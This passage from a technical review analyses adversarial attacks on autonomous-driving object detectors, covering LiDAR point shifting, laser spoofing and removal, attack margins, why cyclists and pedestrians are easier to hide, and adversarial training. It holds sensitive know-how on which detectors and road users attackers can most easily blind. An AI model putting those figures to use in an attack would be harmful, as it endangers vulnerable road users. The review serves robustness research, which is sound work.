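Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) report pedestrians and cyclists separately in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*. They trained a small neural network to produce the attack, instead of running a new search for every scene. The network outputs a slight change to each voxel's features and takes only one or two milliseconds per scene. Its training rewards changes that raise the detector's loss and penalises changes that are large, push everything in one direction, or fall mainly on one coordinate.

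For objects 10 to 30 metres away, the changes were small, averaging 0.9 to 2.6 cm on KITTI, an older driving dataset with three classes, and 0.5 to 1.4 cm on nuScenes.

On KITTI, Abraha and colleagues attacked SECOND, a voxel detector, which lost 13.2% of its AP on pedestrians, 13.9% on cyclists and 0.16% on cars. On nuScenes, they attacked CenterPoint, which lost 31.7% on pedestrians, 8.9% on cars and 5.3% on buses. Its largest loss was 68.4%, on roadside barriers.

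According to the paper's highlights, pedestrians and cyclists are three times as vulnerable as larger vehicles. That factor roughly describes only one comparison, between pedestrians and cars on nuScenes, where pedestrians lost 3.6 times as much. On the same dataset, pedestrians lost 5.9 times as much as buses. On KITTI, pedestrians lost 82 times as much as cars, and cyclists lost 87 times as much.

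The KITTI ratios are no better as a summary, because they divide by the average loss for cars, which is close to zero. That average includes a gain of 1.11% on the cars that are hardest to see. If cars had lost 1% instead of 0.16%, the ratio for pedestrians would have dropped from 82 to 13 with no change in the pedestrians' own loss. The losses themselves are more informative, at about 13% to 14% for pedestrians and cyclists and almost nothing for cars.

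This attack also changes the features after the detector has sorted the points into voxels, so every point stays in its voxel however far its coordinates move. A real attack would have to go through that sorting step. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried something similar on SECOND with KITTI data, using ordinary gradient searches that could move points by up to 10 cm, and SECOND kept more than 98% of its mAP. Abraha and colleagues caused a larger overall loss, 8.3%, perhaps because their network could also change the intensity values and had a looser limit of 20 cm.

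### Whether pillars resist moved points

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar detectors are more robust than voxel detectors to attacks that move points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan had earlier found PointPillars to be the weakest of eight detectors against the same kind of attack. Their results average cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't show which of the three had the largest loss, but they help explain the contradiction.

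The table gives the percentage of mAP that each detector lost on KITTI when an attack could move every point by up to 10 cm. The first column of results is for a white-box attack on the detector itself. The other two are for attacks made on a different network and then transferred to the detector. One of these networks is PointRCNN, another detector, and the other is a segmentation network, which labels individual points instead of drawing boxes.

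| Detector | Input | Attack made on the detector itself | Attack made on PointRCNN | Attack made on a segmentation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 20 | 42 | 40 |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 25 | 47 | 53 |
| SECOND | Voxels | 29 | 50 | 52 |
| PDV | Voxels | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and single points | 50 | 49 | 57 |
| 3DSSD | Single points | 81 | 44 | 38 |
| PointRCNN | Single points | 86 | – | 43 |
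| PointPillars | Pillars | 93 | 19 | 20 |

Attacks made with full knowledge of Voxel-RCNN, Part-A² and SECOND did much less damage than attacks transferred from other detectors, although full knowledge should make an attack more damaging. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute this to the detectors using the mean of a voxel's points as its feature. The gradient, which the attacker uses to decide how to move each point, is then the same for every point in the voxel, so the attack moves them all together and can't rearrange them.

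The grid causes a second problem for the attacker. SECOND's voxels are only 5 cm wide, so a point that moves 10 cm along the road always ends up in a different one. The attacker computed the move for the old arrangement of voxels, but the detector sorts the points into voxels again after they move. In one test with a limit of 7 cm, the attack raised SECOND's mAP by 3%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan then reversed the direction of every move, which lowered the score, and used that version for the voxel detectors in the table. If an attack works better in reverse, its gradient doesn't reliably show which moves will harm detection, so a small loss under that attack is weak evidence of robustness.

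PointPillars gives the attacker much better information because it describes each point by its distance from the pillar's centre and from the average of its neighbours, which gives every point its own gradient. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan removed these two distances, the loss fell from 93% to 36%. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference, so the weakness lies in how PointPillars describes the points rather than in its use of pillars.

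The ranking reverses under the transferred attacks, where PointPillars lost 19% and 20%, less than any other detector. It is very sensitive to moves designed for it but fairly insensitive to others.

This explains the voxel detectors' good results in the older study, but not those of PointPillars in the newer one. Chandorkar and colleagues also used a white-box attack, and PointPillars lost only 10.0% on cars and 23.9% on vulnerable road users. Both teams tested on Waymo, where Zhang, Hou and Yuan found much the same ranking as on KITTI, so the choice of dataset can't be the reason. A tighter limit on how far points could move doesn't easily explain it either, since PointPillars lost 67% of its mAP on KITTI even with a limit of 5 cm.

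The results for added points also conflict, but in the opposite direction. Zhang, Hou and Yuan added 164 points to each KITTI scene and reduced PointPillars' mAP by 10%, while Chandorkar and colleagues reduced its AP on cars by 85.4%. Either the two teams' attacks differ greatly in how well they exploit this detector, or the trained versions of PointPillars differ. Running both sets of attacks on the same trained detectors would show which explanation is correct.

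Until then, the larger reported loss is the better guide to each type of detector's robustness, because a detector that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one. By that standard, neither type is safe from an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. PointPillars lost 93% of its mAP in one study, and CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP on cars in the other.

### Whether denser point clouds help

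Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that detectors were more robust on Waymo than on KITTI. PDV, for example, lost 38% of its mAP on KITTI but 16% on Waymo when the attack could move points by up to 10 cm. They attribute the difference to Waymo's denser point clouds, which come from five LiDAR sensors instead of one and record up to two reflections of each pulse. Abraha and colleagues also suspect that sparse data makes detectors more vulnerable. Their attack caused a loss of 8.3% on KITTI, whose sensor has 64 beams, and 23.9% on nuScenes, whose sensor has 32.

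Chandorkar and colleagues argue instead that density and robustness are largely unrelated, and that dense clouds even give an attacker more detail to manipulate. In their tests, moving points reduced the voxel detectors' car AP far more on the dense Waymo data than on nuScenes. CenterPoint's loss was 65.5% on nuScenes and 91.0% on Waymo, and FocalFormer3D's was 38.9% and 88.5%.

Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion. The pillar detectors' losses on cars were almost the same on both datasets. Higher point density seems to have helped when the attack removed points. At least two of the four detectors lost less than 8% of their car AP on Waymo, while all four lost at least 15% on nuScenes.

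The datasets in all of these comparisons differ in much more than density. Their streets, classes and scoring rules also differ, and Abraha and colleagues used a different detector on each dataset. If attacks mainly turn car boxes the wrong way, Waymo's IoU rule alone would make cars look more vulnerable there.

Chandorkar and colleagues also compared objects within the same dataset, which avoids most of these problems. They counted the points on each object and checked how often the attack succeeded. In most combinations of detector and attack, objects with more points were harder to attack. The number of points made no difference in three combinations: moved points against CenterPoint, moved points against FocalFormer3D, and added points against PointPillars. These three also reduced AP for cars the most on nuScenes. In a few other combinations, more points seemed to make an object easier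 to attack.

Density therefore probably helps against weak and moderate attacks, but not against the strongest ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because objects with more points also tend to be closer and larger.

### What an attacker can do to a real sensor

Chandorkar, Abraha, Zhang and their colleagues all ran digital attacks. Zhang, Hou and Yuan consider their changes to the point cloud plausible even without an attacker, since rain and measurement errors shift points, dark surfaces and dust remove them, and other vehicles' LiDARs add some. This makes the size of the changes plausible, but only an attacker chooses the direction in which each point moves, and that choice causes most of the detection losses.

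Physical attacks on LiDAR use light or electromagnetic interference to disturb the measurement itself, and the attacker doesn't need to know the detector. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reviews such attacks. One device injected up to 4,200 false points with a laser, another injected 16,000 through electromagnetic interference, and others suppressed the real reflections from a chosen direction. Moving points caused some of the largest losses in the digital tests, but it is the least realistic of the three kinds of attack, because none of these methods moves each of roughly 100,000 points by a separately chosen distance of a few centimetres.

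Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested current detectors against the realistic attacks by simulating them on Waymo recordings, using removal rates measured on real hardware. The removal attack deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector aimed at one vehicle. With a sector 20 degrees wide, the nine detectors failed to place an accurate box on the target in 94% to 100% of cases. One of the nine, a fusion model, failed almost every time even though its cameras still had a clear view of the vehicle.

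Average scores barely reflect this. CenterPoint's mAP fell only from 65.7 to 62.4, because the model could still detect the other road users in the scene.

The attacker has to keep the beam on the target. A version of CenterPoint that combines four successive frames missed about 47% of targets after one attacked frame (at a sector width of 40 degrees) and about 90% after four. When the next frame was clean, the miss rate dropped to about 15%, even though the three earlier frames were still corrupted.

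The other attack adds a phantom vehicle 15 to 20 metres ahead. It fooled the detectors in 32% to 54% of cases when it added 500 to 1,000 points and the phantom stayed in one place on the road. Detectors with better scores on clean data generally resisted removal better but accepted phantoms more often. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect a common training method in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes, so the detector learns to accept objects that don't quite fit their surroundings. They did not retrain the detectors without the pasted objects, so their evidence is indirect.

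All the targets and phantoms were vehicles, and the simulation still needs checking against real hardware. Nothing in the geometry suggests that pedestrians would be harder to hide. At 20 metres, a 10-degree sector is 3.5 metres wide, enough to cover a pedestrian and anyone walking beside them. A 20-degree sector is 7 metres wide at that distance, so an attack aimed at a car could also erase a cyclist riding next to it. The success rates would not include that cyclist because they count only the targeted vehicle.

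## Why some road users are easier to hide than others

An attack might hide a cyclist more easily than a car because the detector's confidence in the cyclist was already low before the attack. This explanation has the most direct evidence. Other possible causes are that few pixels or LiDAR points fall on the cyclist, something blocks the view, the training data contains few cyclists, cyclists look too much like pedestrians, or the street differs from those in the training data. Most of these would make the cyclist easier to hide by lowering the detector's confidence before the attack begins.

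### The margin before an attack

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, express the detection margin in logarithms:

g = log s − log τ

Here s is the object's confidence score and τ is the threshold for reporting it. The detector reports the object as long as g is above zero. Because of the logarithms, g depends on the proportion by which the score has to fall, not on the number of points.

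Suppose the detection threshold τ is 0.25, and a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and a cyclist a score of 0.4. The pedestrian's margin is log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 and the cyclist's is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. To bring each score down to the threshold, an attacker has to cut the pedestrian's by 72% but the cyclist's by only 38%.

How much the image has to change also depends on the size of the gradient, b, which measures how quickly g falls when the pixels change in the most damaging direction. To a first approximation, the smallest change that hides a road user is g/b. If b is the same for both road users, a change about 2.7 times smaller is enough to hide the cyclist.

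This ratio depends on the threshold. At τ = 0.1 the margins are 2.20 and 1.39, so the pedestrian's is only 1.6 times as large. A lower threshold therefore makes both people harder to hide and brings the ratio closer to 1.

In practice b is rarely equal. Many detectors compute s by passing an unbounded raw score z through the sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^−z). This function flattens as s approaches 1, so a small drop in z changes a score of 0.9 much less than a score of 0.4. The formula g/b treats the score as if it kept falling at its slow initial rate all the way to the threshold, which makes confident detections look safer than they are.

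Xu and colleagues correct for this with the curvature κ, which measures how the slope changes along the way. After a change of size r, the margin is approximately g − br + ½κr². Setting this to zero and solving for r gives their estimate, which they call Quad-CLEVER:

r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

The table applies both formulas to the invented example, assuming an attack lowers z equally fast for the pedestrian and the cyclist. Distances are in units of z.

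| Road user | Score | g/b | Quad-CLEVER | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Cyclist | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The exact distances differ by a factor of 4.8, so the assumption of equal b understated how exposed the cyclist is.

### How well the margin predicts attack effort

Xu and colleagues tested Quad-CLEVER on BDD100K, which has 100,000 videos uploaded by drivers in the United States, and on EventPed, which has about 9,000 pairs of images from ordinary and event cameras. They trained YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, on each dataset and calculated the Quad-CLEVER estimate for every person it detected. They gave each image the lowest estimate among its detected people, because an attack counted as successful once the detector stopped detecting one of them. They then ran white-box attacks of up to 500 steps and recorded when the detector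 first stopped detecting a person.

One of the attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that harms detection most while staying within the perturbation budget. On BDD100K, the rank correlation between Quad-CLEVER and the number of PGD steps was 0.975, where 1 means identical rankings of the images. Of the hardest fifth of images by Quad-CLEVER, 85% were also in the hardest fifth for PGD, compared with 20% expected by chance.

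Quad-CLEVER's correlation with PGD is partly expected, because PGD follows the same gradient that Quad-CLEVER uses and moves in steps of fixed size, so the number of steps roughly measures distance. TOG, which attacks the detector's objectness scores, is a tougher test. Its correlation with Quad-CLEVER on BDD100K was 0.607, and it fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three. On EventPed, the correlations were 0.922 for PGD and 0.701 for TOG.

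The results show that some people are easier to hide than others even before an attack, and that it is possible to tell roughly which ones. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the confidence score alone, because Xu and colleagues did not test g separately from b and κ. They also did not test cyclists, motorcyclists or cars, so applying the margin argument to differences between classes remains an inference.

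A LiDAR result from Chandorkar and colleagues is consistent with that inference but does not prove it. When their attack moved points in the nuScenes dataset, CenterPoint's AP fell more for vulnerable road users than for cars, although its confidence fell more for cars.

### Few pixels and few points

An object twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels, which can make it harder to detect even without an attack. In *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset*, Ding and Eskandarian (2023) trained a transformer detector, Deformable DETR, with several backbones. On nuImages, a companion to nuScenes containing labelled camera images, the best backbone achieved an mAP of 25.1 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 43.6 for medium-sized objects and 59.9 for those larger than 96 by 96. Size made little difference on KITTI, where mAP was 68.2 for small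 objects and 73.5 for large ones.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule. Ding and Eskandarian average AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalizes the same position error more heavily on small and narrow boxes. If a detector places a 20-pixel-wide pedestrian box 4 pixels too far left, the IoU is 0.67 and the box passes four of the ten thresholds. With the same error, an 80-pixel-wide car box has an IoU of 0.90 and passes nine. A low AP for pedestrians can therefore result from imprecise boxes rather than low confidence.

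LiDAR has a similar problem with small objects. *nuScenes* reports more points on cars than on pedestrians or bicycles at varying distances, because cars have larger and more reflective surfaces. In tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, individual objects with more points were usually harder to attack.

Small size could help or hinder an attacker. A small object gives the detector less evidence, but it also gives the attacker fewer pixels to change, and a patch on a distant person shrinks along with the person. An attack on the whole image can make up for this by changing the surroundings, which the detector also uses.

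Attackers have had the advantage in camera tests so far. Li and colleagues' adversarial objects hid distant vehicles far more often than near ones. Distant vehicles look smaller to the camera, but they probably also had lower confidence scores before the attack, so the result doesn't show whether size or low confidence made them easier to hide.

### Occlusion

Other objects often hide part of a road user, which gives the detector less visual information. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) marks which boxes in its tracking videos show a partly hidden object. Its counts give a share of about 79% for bicycles, 78% for riders, 70% for motorcycles, 65% for cars and 58% for pedestrians.

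Occlusion could help explain why cyclists are easier to hide than cars, but not why pedestrians are, since pedestrians are partly occluded less often than cars. The figures for cyclists may also be too high, because BDD100K puts the rider and the bicycle in separate boxes, and a rider's legs nearly always cover part of the bicycle.

Some evidence also weighs against a simple link between occlusion and vulnerability to attack. EventPed includes night scenes and partly hidden people, yet Xu and colleagues found its images harder to attack than BDD100K's. Their attacks targeted only people the detector had found in the clean image, which may have excluded many of the hardest cases. The datasets also differ in other ways. A fair test would attack the same people with and without something in front of them, and include their scores on the clean images in the comparison.

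### Rarity in the training data

Cyclists and motorcyclists are rare in all the main driving datasets. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues concentrated KITTI's labelling on cars and pedestrians (*Vision meets Robotics*). *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) gives the counts for the Waymo dataset, and Yu and colleagues give those for the BDD100K tracking videos. The papers on KITTI and nuScenes show their counts only as charts, so the table uses the numbers that Ding and Eskandarian report for KITTI and nuImages, except for nuImages bicycles, which come from Katare and colleagues.

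| Dataset | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists or bicycles | Motorcycles | Cars per cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 28,741 | 4,486 | 1,627 | no class | 18 |
| nuImages | 250,269 | 168,580 | 17,060 | 16,779 | 15 |
| Waymo (LiDAR labels) | 6.1 million (all vehicles) | 2.8 million | 67,000 | no class | 91 |
| BDD100K (tracking videos) | 2.6 million | 440,000 | 33,000 | 13,000 | 79 |

Label counts for video datasets overstate the variety a detector sees, because the same person is counted again in every labelled frame. Waymo's 67,000 cyclist labels come from only 620 tracks, each following one cyclist through a scene. The dataset has 23,000 pedestrian tracks and 60,000 vehicle tracks.

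A detector can do better on a rare class than on a common one. On nuImages, Ding and Eskandarian's best model had an AP of 48.7 for pedestrians and 56.4 for motorcycles, although pedestrians outnumber motorcycles ten to one. On KITTI it scored 50.7 for pedestrians and 63.1 for cyclists. Strict scoring of narrow boxes may explain part of the difference.

Katare and colleagues studied imbalance among vulnerable road users, using data that contained 17,060 bicycles and 16,779 motorcycles. (They attribute these counts to nuScenes, but the motorcycle figure exactly matches the total for nuImages.) In normal conditions, SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, achieved an AP of 86.3 for pedestrians, 77.8 for motorcyclists and 54.7 for cyclists. Rarity cannot explain the 23-point gap between motorcyclists and cyclists, because the two classes are almost equally rare in the data.

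The differences grew in poor conditions. Cyclists' AP fell to 7.5 at night and 8.3 in bad weather, but only to 52.3 when the images were rotated.

Other results from the same study do suggest that imbalance matters. When Katare and colleagues added cars, the most common class, scores for cyclists and motorcyclists fell, particularly at night and in bad weather. They suspect the models came to favour the larger class.

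The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by duplicating rare examples, removing common ones, and giving errors on rare classes more weight, with mixed results. On the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, this raised CenterPoint's mAP from 37.4 to 45.2. In another test of CenterPoint, it lowered the score for every class, including cyclists, from 47 to 45. The researchers also found that training on equal numbers of each class doesn't necessarily make a network respond equally well to all of them.

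None of these comparisons includes an attack. They show that rarity probably contributes to low clean performance, and the margin argument suggests that low clean performance makes attacks easier. But no study here varies only the number of cyclists in the training data and then attacks the resulting detectors.

### Why robust training could widen the gap

Rarity may do more harm once developers train a model to withstand attacks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked out why in a simplified setting in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, has to separate two classes, one of which is R times as common as the other. The features of each class follow a normal distribution, and the two classes have different averages but the same spread and correlations. The classifier has unlimited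 training data.

Hu and colleagues compare the best classifier for unaltered data with the best one for data that an attacker can shift by up to ε. In one of their examples, the data has 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features average +1 in the rare class and −1 in the common class, and 48 weak ones average +0.5 and −0.5. The attacker can shift every feature by 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of the weak features' averages, so the robust classifier ignores them.

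On unaltered data, the share of the rare class that a classifier gets wrong is

Φ(log R / (2d′) − d)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the strength of the evidence the classifier uses, and d′ is the strength that remains under attack. For the ordinary classifier, which is designed for inputs without attacks, d and d′ are both √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = 4. For the robust classifier, d is √(4 × 1²) = 2 and d′ is √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5.

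With R = 7.4 (log R = 2), the ordinary classifier misclassifies about 0.01% of the rare class, while the robust one misclassifies 50% of it but less than 0.1% of the common class. A classifier that has to allow for an attacker cannot rely as much on the features, so it relies more on which class is common. For comparison, pedestrians outnumber bicycles by about 10 to 1 in nuImages.

In this setting, Hu and colleagues prove that robust training always widens the gap in clean accuracy when one class is more common, and that the widening increases with R as long as no class has an error above 50%. The result depends heavily on the normal distribution. With Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values far more often, robust training can leave the gap unchanged or narrow it.

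Their experiments reflect this. Robust training widened the gap at imbalances of 2, 5 and 10 to 1 on artificial data and on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The effect grew with the imbalance on the artificial data and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it almost disappeared at 5 and 10 to 1, because the ordinary classifier already got nearly all of the rare class wrong.

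The theory covers accuracy on clean images, not attacked ones, and Hu and colleagues did not test object detectors. It also can't explain why ordinary detectors lose vulnerable road users more often than cars, because it describes the effects of robust training. It does give a reason to check cyclist detection separately after such training, even on clean images.

### Resemblance to another class

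A cyclist looks much like a pedestrian from the waist up, and a bicycle has two wheels and handlebars like a motorcycle. These similarities can split the detector's score between classes. If a detector scores the same person 0.45 as a cyclist and 0.40 as a pedestrian, the margin for "cyclist" is 0.59 at τ = 0.25. A single class for both, with the combined score of 0.85, would have a margin of 1.22, about twice as large.

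Katare and colleagues found that both of their CNNs mixed up cyclists and motorcyclists even on images without an attack when the training classes were unbalanced. In a vision transformer, maps of the image areas that influenced the output for "motorcyclist" still included features of a cyclist. This confusion is a plausible reason for the cyclists' low AP, although the study doesn't measure how much of the 23-point gap it explains.

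A rare class can also benefit from resembling a common one. KITTI labels sitting people separately, and Ding and Eskandarian had only 172 of them for training, against 3,630 pedestrians. Their best model scored 52.4 for sitting people, slightly more than for pedestrians. They suggest that the detector could reuse features it had learned from pedestrians. The test set contained only 50 sitting people, so the score is uncertain.

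The two effects are compatible because a detector trained on many pedestrians may easily detect a person and still give that person the wrong label. A cyclist's resemblance to a pedestrian should therefore make mislabelling attacks easier. It does not necessarily help an attacker remove the cyclist from the output, which requires pushing both the "cyclist" and "pedestrian" scores below the threshold. Studies that count any wrong label as a successful attack would overstate how often such cyclists go undetected.

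### Streets that differ from the training data

Detectors usually do worse in places or conditions that their training data hardly cover, and some datasets cover little. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI's raw data in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight on five days in autumn 2011. Sun and colleagues report a pronounced gap between the American areas in the Waymo dataset.

It is easy to mistake a difficult scene for an unfamiliar one. Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on equal numbers of BDD100K images from different conditions and tested each version on the others:

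| Training images | AP by day | AP at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times (mostly night) | 25.9 | 25.3 |

The daytime detector lost 7 points on the darker images. But a detector trained on such images scored only 1.7 points higher on them than the daytime detector did, so most of the loss came from the images being harder, not from the change of conditions. On roads outside cities, the detector trained on city streets even outscored the one trained on those roads, by 26.5 to 24.3.

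*nuScenes* contains night scenes in both its training and its test data, but detectors did far worse on them. At night, mAP was 55% and 58% lower than on the full validation set (data kept out of training) for two camera detectors, and 36% lower for the LiDAR detector PointPillars. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness alone can't explain PointPillars' drop. The mix of places and road users at night probably differs too. On data from Singapore alone, mAP was only 1% to 8% lower than on the full set.

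These scores are averages over classes and come from unattacked data. If an unfamiliar street lowers cyclists' scores more than cars', cyclists will have smaller margins there and be easier to hide. This is reasonable to expect, but it has less direct evidence than the other causes considered here.

### Road users without a label

All of these comparisons leave out people for whom the detector has no class. The nuScenes dataset has labels for 23 kinds of object, including wheelchairs, strollers, and personal mobility devices such as scooters and Segways. Its detection task merges similar labels and removes those with fewer than 10,000 examples. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian", while wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices become "void", along with animals and debris.

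Other datasets leave out even more. KITTI puts Segways in a "Misc" class with trailers. Waymo labels road users only as vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts pedestrians and riders in BDD100K together as persons, but motorcycles as vehicles. The same paper describes EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 cities in 12 European countries and was designed to label pedestrians, cyclists and other riders in more detail.

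Even datasets that label these road users contain few examples of them. Katare and colleagues count 2,281 people with personal mobility devices, 0.33% of all annotations in their data. If Ding and Eskandarian's count of 168,580 pedestrians in nuImages includes every type of person, at most 862 of them are wheelchair users, people with strollers or police officers.

A detector may still find a person in a wheelchair and report a pedestrian, much as KITTI's sitting people seem to have benefited from resembling people on foot. It may also miss the person. If developers drop the "void" boxes during training, they train the detector to treat the people in those boxes as background, which would lower its scores and margins for them.

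The standard nuScenes score can't show which of these happens, because it does not count missed wheelchair users, or missed people on e-scooters and similar devices, as errors. An attack that hid all of them in the test set would leave mAP unchanged.

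## Adversarial training of detectors and the attacks and objects it leaves uncovered

In adversarial training, developers attack the training images, keep the correct boxes and labels, and train the detector to find the objects anyway. The method adds no computing time in the vehicle, because it changes only the detector's parameters. But it protects best against attacks like those used in training. The detector may still fail when an attacker uses another method, targets another class of object, or covers a larger area.

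### One training step

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the developer's:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's usual search for the perturbation δ that most raises the loss L. The outer part adjusts the detector's parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images, averaged over the training data (E). Each adjustment changes which perturbation is worst, so the attack has to run again for every batch of images.

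Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made an early attempt to apply adversarial training to detectors. Each training step first adds random noise to the images, within the budget ε. The algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by ε in that direction, and clips the result to within ε of the original value. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 might become 123 after the noise, move to 131, and be clipped to 128. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the detector's weights θ slightly to lower the loss on these images.

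An attack with twenty small steps would usually find a more damaging perturbation than an attack with one large step, but it would take about twenty times as long, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

### Two kinds of error

An image classifier can only get the label wrong, while a detector's loss also counts misplaced boxes. Zhang and Wang calculated how the classification loss and the box loss respond to changes in each pixel, and found that a change that raises one loss often has little effect on the other or even lowers it.

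Suppose that raising a pixel's value by one level adds 0.03 to the classification loss but subtracts 0.04 from the box loss. An attack on the sum of the two losses will lower that pixel's value. This makes the box harder to place but the class easier to recognise, so training on the attacked image does less to improve the detector's ability to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

The classification and localization losses are not independent, because both tasks use features from the same backbone. Attacks on classification also shifted the boxes, and attacks on localization also lowered classification accuracy.

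Zhang and Wang therefore made two attacked versions of every training image, one aimed at the classes and one at the boxes, and trained on whichever produced the higher total loss. The table compares this method with simpler kinds of training for SSD, a one-stage detector, using mAP on VOC2007 photographs with ε = 8. DAG and RAP are other researchers' attacks that Zhang and Wang did not use in training.

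| Trained on | Clean images | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacks on classes | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Attacks on boxes | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacks on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The worse of two separate attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

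Training on the sum of the losses gave the lowest score of the four attack-trained detectors in three of the five columns, including clean images. Choosing between two separate attacks worked better in all five. This does not follow from the mathematics alone, because for small changes an attack on the sum raises the total loss fastest. The evidence for separate attacks is therefore experimental, and the comparison with the sum covers only one detector.

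Even the best method cut mAP on clean images from 72.1 to 48.0, a loss of a third. On COCO, which has more classes, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8. This is a bad tradeoff for a car, because all vehicles have to detect people in ordinary traffic and few will ever meet an attacker. Zhang and Wang also found that their detectors still struggled with small objects and with classes that look alike. Both problems apply to a distant cyclist, who appears small and resembles other classes.

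### Which attacks to train on

Winter and colleagues gave up much less for robustness in 2026. They took detectors pretrained on clean COCO images and fine-tuned them on VOC2007 photographs altered by the four attacks in their benchmark. CAA and EBAD make detectors mislabel objects, PhantomSponges makes them detect objects that aren't there, and OSFD causes errors of any kind.

The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 after each kind of fine-tuning. CAA and EBAD are at the highest strengths Winter and colleagues used for training, which are strong enough for people to see the changes to the image.

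| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
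| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

OSFD was the best single attack to train on. Training YOLOv3 on it raised the share of real objects the model found and labelled correctly under OSFD from 26% to 78%, while the share on clean images fell only from 86% to 82%. Training on PhantomSponges, which adds the same noise to every image, helped much less against the other attacks.

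The results also show that a detector can fail against an attack it did not train on. After training on EBAD, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 66.0 under EBAD but 49.4 under OSFD, and Faster R-CNN dropped further, from 64.5 to 33.7. The strength of the training attack also matters. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on a much fainter version of EBAD, the detector kept nearly all of its clean mAP but scored below 40 under OSFD and under the stronger versions of CAA and EBAD in the table.

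Training on a mixture of three parts OSFD to one part EBAD gave the best overall defence. Compared with training on OSFD alone, it raised the mAP under EBAD from 53.5 to 64.8 and lowered the mAP on clean images by half a point. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims: OSFD mainly disrupts where the detector locates objects, while EBAD mainly disrupts how it classifies them. Faster R-CNN gained about as much from the same mixture.

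They also tried leaving some of the training images clean, and advise against it. With CAA on only a quarter of the images, clean mAP recovered by 2 points, but mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. The evidence is less clear for OSFD training, where attacking a quarter of the images was enough for an mAP of 64.1 under that attack. Clean mAP was 74.1 with OSFD on a quarter of the images, 71.8 on half and 73.5 on all of them, with no obvious reason for the dip, so a gap of one or two points between mixtures could easily be chance.

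Part of the improvement comes from the detector becoming more familiar with the kind of image in the test. Fine-tuning on clean VOC2007 photographs, which contain no attacks, raised the mAP under the faint version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. A vehicle would not have this advantage on a street unlike those in its training data. Winter and colleagues leave open how well the protection carries over to other weather, lighting and sensors.

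A larger problem is that the attacks weren't updated as the detectors trained. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, or about two and a half days for the roughly 5,000 training images, so repeating it for each of YOLOv3's 50 passes through the data would take four months. Winter and colleagues used a fixed set of attacked images instead, and they seem to have tested the finished detectors with attacks computed for the original ones. Some scores rose under attack. The detector trained on EBAD, for example, scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under faint EBAD, which would be unlikely if the attack had been computed for the finished detector.

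The scores therefore measure how well the detectors withstand attacks made for their predecessors. An attacker with access to the new detector could probably do more damage. The scores are also averages over VOC2007's 20 classes, which include furniture and animals as well as people, bicycles and cars, so they don't show whether detection improved equally for each kind of road user.

### Balancing clean and attacked LiDAR scenes

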